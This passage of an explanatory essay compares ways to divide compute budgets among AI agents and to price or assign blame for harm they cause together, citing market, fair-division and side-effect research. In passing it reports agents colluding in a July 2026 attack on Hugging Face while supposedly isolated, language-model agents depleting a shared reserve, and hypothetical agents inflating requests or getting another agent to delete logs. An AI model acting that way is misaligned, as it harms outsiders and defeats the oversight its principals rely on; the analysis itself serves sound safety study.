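| Requests, cut in proportion | 5.6 | 4.4 | 41.3 | 19.1 |
| Equal shares, then trade | 2 | 8 | 52 | 12 |
| Everything to X | 10 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

*Equal shares* require knowing only the number of agents. They favour agents with small jobs, such as X, which gets three hours that it can barely use, and anyone who can add more agents.

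*Shares by estimated need* require somebody to know how many hours each agent can use well, here two for X and eight for Y. This rule favours large jobs, whatever they are worth. If Y's work were worth only half a point an hour, Y would still get eight hours, and total output would be 24 points instead of the 28 that X could produce alone.

With *requests to a coordinator*, the agents estimate their own needs. X can use all ten hours and Y can use eight, so they request 18 in total and the coordinator scales both requests down in proportion. This favours the agent that asks for the most. If Y exaggerated and asked for 40 hours, it would get eight.

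With *trade*, each agent needs to know only what an hour is worth to itself. If X and Y start with equal shares, X can sell Y the three hours that are worth 1 point each to X and 4 points each to Y. At a price of 2 points an hour, X gains 3 points and Y gains 6. The people outside the company lose another 15 points. Trade favours agents that have something to sell or the means to buy.

Giving X two hours and Y eight produces the most output, but it also does the most harm, because Y works for as long as it usefully can. Moving one of X's less useful hours to Y adds 3 points of output and 5 points of harm. If Y did less than 3 points of harm an hour, the most productive split would also be the best one for everybody. The company can't tell how much harm Y does by looking at output.

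### Allocating by marginal gain

With two agents, the company can find the most productive split by hand. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) describes a method that works for thousands of agents. Its example is an advertiser with one budget and many potential customers. Each customer is a separate decision process that moves between states such as "not interested" and "comparing products". Each advertisement costs money and changes the chances that the customer moves to the next state.

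The method has two stages. For each process, software first calculates the highest expected value that the process could produce with every possible budget, instead of with one fixed budget. It then hands out the money in small pieces. Each piece goes to the process with the highest marginal gain, which is

extra value / extra budget

X has the highest marginal gain, 10 points an hour for two hours. Y has the next highest, 4 points an hour for eight hours. Giving X two hours and Y eight uses up the budget, and this is the split that produces 52 points.

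Always taking the best next piece works only if each process gains less and less from extra budget. Many jobs don't fit this pattern. A job might be worth 24 points with six hours and nothing with fewer, so the first hour looks worthless. Boutilier and Lu deal with this by letting a process choose at random, the same remedy that Brooks and Geoffrion noted for prices. If a coin toss decides whether the process does the job, it uses three hours and earns 12 points on average. The job is then worth 4 points for each hour of budget, and the method can compare it with the others.

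In a simulation with 1,000 customers in different states, dividing the budget by marginal gain brought the advertiser between 8 and 13 per cent more than equal shares, depending on the total budget. In a much larger model based on a real advertiser's records, the improvement was at most 6.5 per cent. Equal shares did fairly well for a method that requires no calculation.

Because the processes choose at random and customers are unpredictable, the spending stays within the budget only on average. In one set of 30 simulated runs, the advertiser exceeded its total budget 13 times, once by 11.7 per cent. Holding every customer to a strict share prevented most of the overspending but cut the return by half or more. Dividing the remaining money again after every step worked better. It kept the total within the limit in all 100 runs with about the same return as before, although it lowered the return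 by 10 to 12 per cent in the larger model. In *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017) instead calculate an upper bound on the chance that a group of agents will exceed its limit.

The method maximises only what the values include. Boutilier and Lu allow an advertisement's cost to include the annoyance it may cause, so the calculation can include harm to others if somebody supplies a figure for it. If the company subtracts the 5 points of harm for each of Y's hours, Y's marginal gain falls from 4 to −1, and the same procedure gives all ten hours to X.

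Dividing a budget is harder when one agent's work affects another's. *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues), which developed the approach that Boutilier and Lu build on, assumes that resources given to one task don't influence the state of any other. If Y's jobs slowed X down, the value of an hour to X would depend on how many hours Y had, and nobody could calculate the two values separately. *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Dolgov and Durfee) calculates the division and the agents' plans together and maximises the welfare of the whole group. That group includes only the agents, so harm to people outside it counts only if it lowers some agent's score.

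### Markets inside computers

All of these methods need a coordinator who knows what every agent could do with every budget. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, argued that large computer systems were becoming too complicated for that. They proposed "agoric systems", in which programs buy processor time and memory and sell services to one another. A program doesn't need information about other programs' demand for the processor, because the price reflects it. It only has to check that it can sell its results for more than it pays for its inputs. Wellman (1993), in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, built artificial economies on the same principle, and noted that prices coordinate decisions with little communication only under certain conditions.

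Miller and Drexler also explained that equal shares reward users for splitting one program into many. Many computers give every running program an equal turn on the processor, so a user who splits one program into nine gets nine turns. If one other program is running, its share falls from a half to a tenth. They compared this to a common pasture that everyone has a reason to overgraze. They proposed giving each program its own processor time to use or sell, so that users would not get more time by starting more programs.

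They did not expect markets to replace all central planning, because keeping accounts and negotiating take computing time. For a small enough transaction, the bookkeeping takes more time than it saves. They therefore expected small programs to group into something like firms, which would trade with each other but not internally.

One of their assumptions no longer holds for many agents. A difference they listed between computer markets and human ones is that activity inside a computer need not cause pollution or affect anyone who hasn't consented to it. That is reasonable for a program that sorts a list and returns the result. But an agent that sends emails, deletes databases or sets wages affects people outside the market, and the price of processor time doesn't include their losses.

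#### Spawn

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built and tested a market of this kind, called *Spawn*, which sold idle time on office computers. Programs submitted sealed bids for the next slice of time, often a minute long, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. If X bid 10 and Y bid 4, X would pay 4. Since X's own bid doesn't set the price, X has a reason to bid what the slice is worth to it.

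Spawn had its own conservation rule, under which a program could divide its income among helpers on other machines but couldn't create money. In a simulation with 36 machines, three programs with incomes in the ratio 10 : 5 : 1 received computing time in the ratio 12.11 : 4.68 : 1. Waldspurger and colleagues called this reasonably fair, but only in the sense that each program's share of the computing time was close to its share of the money.

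The prices could be unstable. In a separate test of a single repeated auction, three bidders had steady incomes of $1, $2 and $3 a round, and the price still swung between $3 and $8. Over time it averaged $6, the sum of their incomes. The researchers concluded that it would be simpler to skip the auction and divide each machine's time in proportion to income.

If a market ends up dividing machine time in proportion to income, whoever sets the incomes decides how the time is divided. In Spawn, human administrators negotiated the users' funding, partly according to how important their work was. The market then helped programs find cheap machines and respond to changes in demand. The researchers made no attempt to protect the market from users who forged money or cheated other programs.

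### Equal starting endowments

For agents that act for many different people, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting incomes by giving each user the same amount of a special currency. Their agents would bid with it for computing power, data and priority in busy systems. Users would have equal purchasing power but need not end up with the same resources, since each could spend the currency on what mattered most to them. An agent could also let another agent have a hotel booking, for example, in return for compensation, and spend that on something its user wanted more.

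The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources by auction, each starting with the same amount of money. The result should pass his *envy test*, which requires that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose X and Y each have 16 credits and belong to different users, and each leftover credit is worth 1 point to its user. At a price of 2 credits an hour, X buys two hours and keeps 12 credits, while Y spends everything on eight hours. X's user gets 20 points from the work and 12 from the leftover credits, a total of 32, but would get only 26 from Y's eight hours and no credits. Y's user gets 32 points from the work, but would get only 20 from X's two hours and 12 credits. Neither user envies the other, so the division passes the test. However, this division also does the most harm to outsiders, who take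 no part in the auction and whose envy is not counted in the test.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people who have no agent, or don't want one in such a market, would need some other protection. They also accept that equal funds may not make the competition fair, because a more capable agent can bid more cleverly and get more out of what it buys. They cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

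The "price of fairness" is the welfare lost by choosing a fair division instead of the one with the highest total. With the original ten hours, if the company counts only output, equal shares score 9 points lower than the split with the highest output (43 versus 52). If it also counts the harm, equal shares score 6 points higher than that split, but 10 points lower than giving all ten hours to X.

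### Extra agents and growing wealth

Giving every agent an equal endowment brings back the problem that users can gain by starting more agents. If ten users share 100 hours equally and one of them registers ten extra accounts, that user holds 11 of the 20 shares and gets 55 hours instead of 10. Giving the endowment to each user instead of each agent removes the reason to start more agents, but people can still gain by registering fake users.

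Tomašev and colleagues would require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Some systems ask verified people to vouch for new users, while others scan a person's iris to produce a code that shows whether that person has registered before. Such checks would make false accounts harder to create, but many agents work for companies or groups, and proof that a person is unique doesn't help decide how much a hospital's agents should get compared with a student's.

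Even if all agents start with the same number of credits, they may not stay equal. Suppose one agent increases its credits by 10 per cent a round and another by 5 per cent. After 20 rounds, the first has about two and a half times as many as the second. Tomašev and colleagues expect the gap to keep growing, because users with more money can buy more capable agents, which then earn more.

One remedy is to issue new credits regularly and prevent users from hoarding old ones. The agent in the example would then have an advantage within each round but couldn't increase it from one round to the next. But expiring credits encourage agents to spend them on things they hardly need, as a department might at the end of its financial year. Another remedy, from *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, is to collect what the host computers earn and distribute it to users, who can then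 launch more agents. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss limits on exchanging special currencies for ordinary money. Without such limits, a rich user could buy a larger endowment.

### When the people harmed have no say

None of these remedies would help the people harmed by Y. X sold its three spare hours voluntarily and both agents gained, but the sale left everyone together 6 points worse off. An allowance that agents can trade tends to end up with whichever agent gains the most from it, and that agent may also do the most harm.

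The people harmed could receive currency and bid against Y. They lose 5 points for each hour Y works, so together they should be willing to outbid Y's 4. But if the loss is spread over 100 people, each loses only 0.05 points an hour, and none has much reason to bid. It also seems unfair to make them pay to avoid being harmed.

Alternatively, Y could be required to get their permission for each hour it runs. They would want at least 5 points and Y could offer at most 4, so Y would not run and X would get all ten hours. This protects people who have no money, but somebody has to find them all, and one person could block a useful job by refusing every reasonable offer.

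The agents could also trade permits for harm instead of computing hours. If the company issued permits for 10 points of harm, Y could work for two hours at most. X would use the other eight, for a total output of 34 points, or 24 after subtracting the harm. Trading permits can't increase the total harm, but it can shift harm from one group of people to another. Tomašev and colleagues describe an auction that divides only resources, but they point out that theories of fair division can cover burdens and risks as well as goods.

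A charge on Y's hours would be simpler. Y can pay 4 points minus the charge for each hour, and X can pay 1, so any charge above 3 points an hour gives all the hours to X. The company needs only a rough idea of the harm to set such a charge. But the company's output would fall from 52 points to 28, so it has little reason to introduce the charge unless somebody outside forces it to.

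## When agents within their budgets cause harm together

In the examples so far, one agent's plan was enough to cause the harm. Agents can also do harm together that none of them would do alone, so the assumption that limiting each agent also limits the group needs a separate test.

Suppose 20 agents use a server that can handle 100 requests a second and crashes above that. Each agent is allowed 8 requests a second, so all 20 together could send 160. If 12 agents use their full allowance, they send 96 requests a second and the server keeps running. If a 13th does the same, the total rises to 104 and the server crashes for everyone, although every agent has kept within its allowance.

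Cutting each allowance to 5 prevents the crash. But when ten of the agents are idle, the other ten can send only 50 requests a second in total, which leaves half the server's capacity unused. The lower allowance also works for at most 20 agents, since a twenty-first raises the total to 105. The conservation rule solves this only if one principal hands out all the budgets, because two companies that each limit their own agents to a total of 60 can still crash the server.

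### Three ways to share a server

A principal could instead let the agents draw on a shared pool, charge a price that rises with the load, or have the agents take turns. If every busy agent wants to send 8 requests a second, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Requests a second with 20 busy agents | With 10 busy agents | Communication needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance of 8 each | 160 (crash) | 80 | None |
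| Allowance of 5 each | 100 | 50 | None |
| Shared pool of 100 | 100 | 80 | A common counter checks every request |
| Price that rises with load | About 100, at the right price | 80 | The server announces its price |
| Turns, ten agents at a time | 80 | 40 on average | A timetable and a shared clock |

The shared pool wastes the least capacity, and it works for any number of agents. The server's owner can keep the count and refuse every request after the hundredth, including those from agents whose principals the owner has never heard of. However, the pool favours whoever asks first. Twelve quick agents could take 8 requests each, leaving 4 for the thirteenth and none for the other seven.

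If requests have a price, the agents don't have to exchange messages, but they react to past load. Suppose each of 20 agents sends 8 requests when the price is low and 2 when it is high. At the low price they send 160 requests and crash the server. The price then rises and the load falls to 40, so the price drops and the load returns to 160. Copies of one model might well react in step like this. Smaller price changes would reduce the swings, but the server would still need a cap.

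Once agents have a timetable, they can take turns without exchanging messages. This suits work that can wait, but an idle agent's turn goes unused unless it can message another agent to pass the turn on.

### Experiments with a shared reserve

A server recovers when the load falls. Other shared resources, such as fish stocks, regrow more slowly after heavy use. A common model of this is

growth = rate × stock × (1 − stock / capacity)

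A stock with a growth rate of 0.4 and a capacity of 100 grows fastest at 50, where it gains 10 units a round. Four agents with an allowance of 2.5 units each can take all 10 and leave the stock at 50. But if a bad round reduces the stock to 30, growth falls to 8.4 and the same allowances drain it further every round, so a safe allowance has to shrink with the stock.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents would limit their use of a shared resource on their own. Four copies of one model each managed a simulated household that produced electricity by day and needed it at night. They could store energy, cut their own use, and give to or draw from a shared reserve that regrew much as the fish stock did. They were instructed to keep their own supply going. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to preserve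 the reserve.

The researchers ran this with small GPT and Gemini models and with Grok 4.3, and varied how fast the reserve regrew. All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand was no higher than its fastest possible regrowth. When demand was 20 per cent higher than that, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest possible regrowth. Within five to seven rounds the reserve had fallen below its most productive level, which left the agents less energy to draw on in later rounds.

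Scarcity alone doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that agents that cared only about their own supply would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The models behaved more like agents that put little weight on the future. The experiment was a simplified simulation in which the agents themselves bore the losses. It shows that choices that look reasonable individually can ruin a shared resource, but because it set no limit on withdrawals, it doesn't measure how well allowances would prevent that.

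Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite similar results from GovSim, a 2024 test in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. They also cite experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably make agents cooperate. Elinor Ostrom found that human communities have often done better by monitoring use and punishing overuse with gradually increasing penalties.

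Communication might have helped the agents in the energy test agree to use less, but it can also help agents do harm. OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated took part, and that they achieved together what they could not have done individually. A principal who gives 700 agents a small budget each should therefore consider what they could do as a team with all 700 budgets.

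### Who pays when the harm takes two agents

Suppose two agents, X and Y, each want to send 60 requests a second to a server that can handle 100. If both do, the server crashes and its other users lose 12 hours of work, worth 12 points. X would lose 8 points by waiting until night and Y would lose 7, so the total loss is smallest if only Y waits.

Neither agent would have caused any harm alone, so an account that records only what each would have done by itself shows zero for both. The principal, or whoever runs the server, needs a rule for dividing the 12 points:

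| Rule | X pays if both run | Y pays if both run | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm each agent's presence adds | 12 | 12 | One waits |
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | Both run |
| The last to act pays (here Y) | 0 | 12 | Y waits |

The crash requires both X and Y, so the presence of each adds 12 points of harm. Charging each agent the full 12 points makes the total charge 24 points for 12 points of harm, but it gives each agent the right motive, because waiting loses it fewer than 12 points. The agents still have to settle which of them waits. If they choose at the same moment, both may wait or both may run.

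Charging each agent an equal share of the harm doesn't prevent the crash. Each agent would lose more by waiting than its share of 6 points, so both run. Equal shares still seem fairer, because they add up to the actual harm.

Charging the agent that acts last prevents the crash as long as that agent can see that the first has started. It also gives both agents a reason to start early. If Y starts first, X has to wait, which loses a point more than necessary.

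Charging each agent for the harm it adds fails badly when a third agent also sends 60 requests. Any two of them are enough to crash the server, so removing one would not prevent the crash. Each agent is therefore charged nothing for a crash that all three caused together, and none has a reason to wait, even if waiting would hardly hinder it.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each agent adds across every possible order of arrival. With three agents, the second to arrive always causes the crash. Each agent is second in a third of the orders, so each is charged 4 points. With only X and Y, each is charged 6 points, so the rule has the same weakness as equal shares. It also requires a lot of calculation, since 20 agents can form about a million groups.

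Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide the harm according to how much each agent could have reduced it. Their example is a warehouse where one robot with a large shelf can use a narrow corridor harmlessly, but several at once block it for people. A central monitor asks how low the harm could have been if one robot had carried something else and the others had done the same as before. Leaving out a tiny correction term, each robot's raw blame is

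½ × (worst possible harm + reduction the robot could have made)

and the monitor scales these figures so that they add up to the actual harm. If the actual harm is 12, which is also the worst possible, and one robot could have reduced it by 12 and the other by 4, their raw blame is 12 and 8. They pay 7.2 and 4.8 points. A robot that could have done nothing at all would still pay 4 of the 12 points, which is hard to justify as blame.

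In a test, two real robots making deliveries entered harmful states 40.3 per cent of the time with no penalty and 38.9 per cent with a penalty for the harm each one added. The rate was 10.3 per cent with a version of the blame method that also predicted penalties for new situations. The layout of the room made it impossible to avoid all harm. The method needs a monitor that already has a definition of harm and can work out what would have happened otherwise, which is much easier with two robots in a room than with agents from different companies.

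### Teams that coordinate to avoid harm

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) compared equal shares with coordination. In the simulation, robots pushed boxes in adjoining rooms. On some floors, neighbours who pushed at the same time made a loud noise, which carried a 10-point penalty. Each robot could give up performance on its own task, up to a fixed limit called slack, to reduce the noise.

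Coordinating robots chose their actions with their neighbours. The others didn't communicate, and each learned from an equal share of the penalty. With six robots, coordination removed about 60 per cent of the side effects, and learning from equal shares removed about 50 per cent. In another six-robot comparison, coordinating robots used 2.6 per cent of their slack on average, while the others used 9.5 per cent. Coordinating robots probably used less because they can decide which one gives way, while robots that don't coordinate may all give way at once.

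The largest reduction was 90 per cent, with seven coordinating robots, and it used 36 per cent of the slack. The researchers assumed that harm appears immediately, is never catastrophic and involves only small groups of neighbours, and that human feedback contains no mistakes.

An agent can also take others into account without their cooperation. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add the reward that others can expect afterwards to the agent's own:

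score = own reward + weight × others' expected future reward

One test used a simulated shared kitchen in which the first cook left traces of peanut and the next cook had an allergy. An agent that considered only its own reward left the mess, and the next cook couldn't work. An agent that imagined itself as the next cook spent one step cleaning, but this didn't help because the agent had no allergy itself and didn't account for one. The considerate agent spent two steps disinfecting the kitchen, and the next cook lost no time. Measures based on the agent's own abilities, such as attainable utility preservation, could miss the allergy in the same way.

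A 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* includes a test with two agents working at the same time. Both needed the only key to a workshop:

| Weight on the other agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave the second almost no weight, it left with the key. Returning the key lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second 90, so any weight above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent also let the second use the key first, which only moved 8 points of loss from the second agent to the first. A rough weight was therefore good enough, much as a rough charge was enough to stop the database agent from borrowing another team's machine.

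In these tests, only one agent was learning, and it had good information about what the other wanted. When Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted the method for their two robots, the rate of harmful states was 46.8 per cent, somewhat higher than with no penalty. They say sharing the penalty made each robot less careful.

### The clinginess dilemma

Another scenario in *Be Considerate* shows how an agent's concern for one person can restrict another agent. Three agents have to cross a map, and the shortest path runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the first agent gives the owner's losses a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If it gives them a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because keeping the next agent out is worth 200 points to it, and the next agent has to take the long way round.

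TurnTrout calls an agent *clingy* if it avoids having effects itself and also stops other people from having them. An agent that is penalized for every change around it, whoever caused it, has a reason to be clingy, like the agent that took the sushi off the belt.

The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent only for its own effects and not for other people's choices, but the agent could then avoid penalties by getting others to cause the harm. If it moves a vase and somebody else then decides to break it, the agent isn't penalized for the breakage. An agent whose goal requires the vase to be broken could therefore persuade or threaten somebody into breaking it. The database agent could ask another agent to delete the logs and incur no penalty for the deletion.

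TurnTrout worked out a way to separate the agent's effects from other people's, assuming the agent can perfectly predict what everyone would do. He found that it removes clinginess only by assuming nobody can manipulate the other people. He came to doubt that any concise rule could tell manipulation from ordinary influence without a judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

*Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) addresses part of the problem. Its method rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible. Because this could also lead the agent to interfere with others, the method ignores any task that would have become impossible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. The paper shows that this removes the motive to interfere when events are fully predictable, but the method doesn't stop an agent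 from causing harm through somebody else.

### Taxes and bargaining between principals

If X and Y belong to different companies, neither company can set both agents' budgets. Economists have two classic answers to this kind of problem. Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that the state should tax activities that harm others, so that whoever causes the harm takes it into account. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement by themselves, no matter who holds the rights.

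A simple tax on daytime requests could prevent the crash. An agent that sends 60 requests a second by day is taxed 60 times the rate, so Y waits if the rate is above 7/60, or about 0.117 points, and X waits if it is above 8/60, or about 0.133. Between these rates, Y waits and X runs, which is the best outcome. Below this range both run, and above it both wait and the server is idle. The range is narrow, and finding it requires knowing both agents' costs. The tax also makes Y wait unnecessarily on a day when X has no work. A tax that depends on the load would avoid this, but it would have the same delays as any price that rises with load.

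Bargaining uses what the companies already know about their own costs. If the server's users have a right to uninterrupted service, the companies must prevent the crash or pay for it. Y waits, and X's company might pay it up to 8 points to do so. If the companies instead have the right to send as many requests as they like, the users can pay Y between 7 and 12 points to wait, so Y still waits but the users bear the cost.

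With AI agents, the second arrangement has a particular weakness, because a company that users pay not to run its agents can start more copies and demand payment for stopping each one. Giving the right to the users removes that incentive. Software might make negotiation much cheaper than in Coase's day, but somebody would still have to enforce the agreement. If the users have no part in the negotiation and the crash doesn't affect X and Y, the two companies have no reason to prevent it.

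Whether either solution is practical depends on who has authority over the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can charge all its agents directly. Several organisations can agree on a charge and on who collects it, or bargain within the agreed rules. In an open environment, there may be nobody to collect a tax or enforce a bargain.

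The server's owner can still refuse the hundred-and-first request without knowing who sent it or who is to blame. But many things that agents can damage together have no owner who can set such a limit. If thousands of agents each send a few misleading messages, for example, people may stop trusting the messages they receive, and no single party can cap the total.
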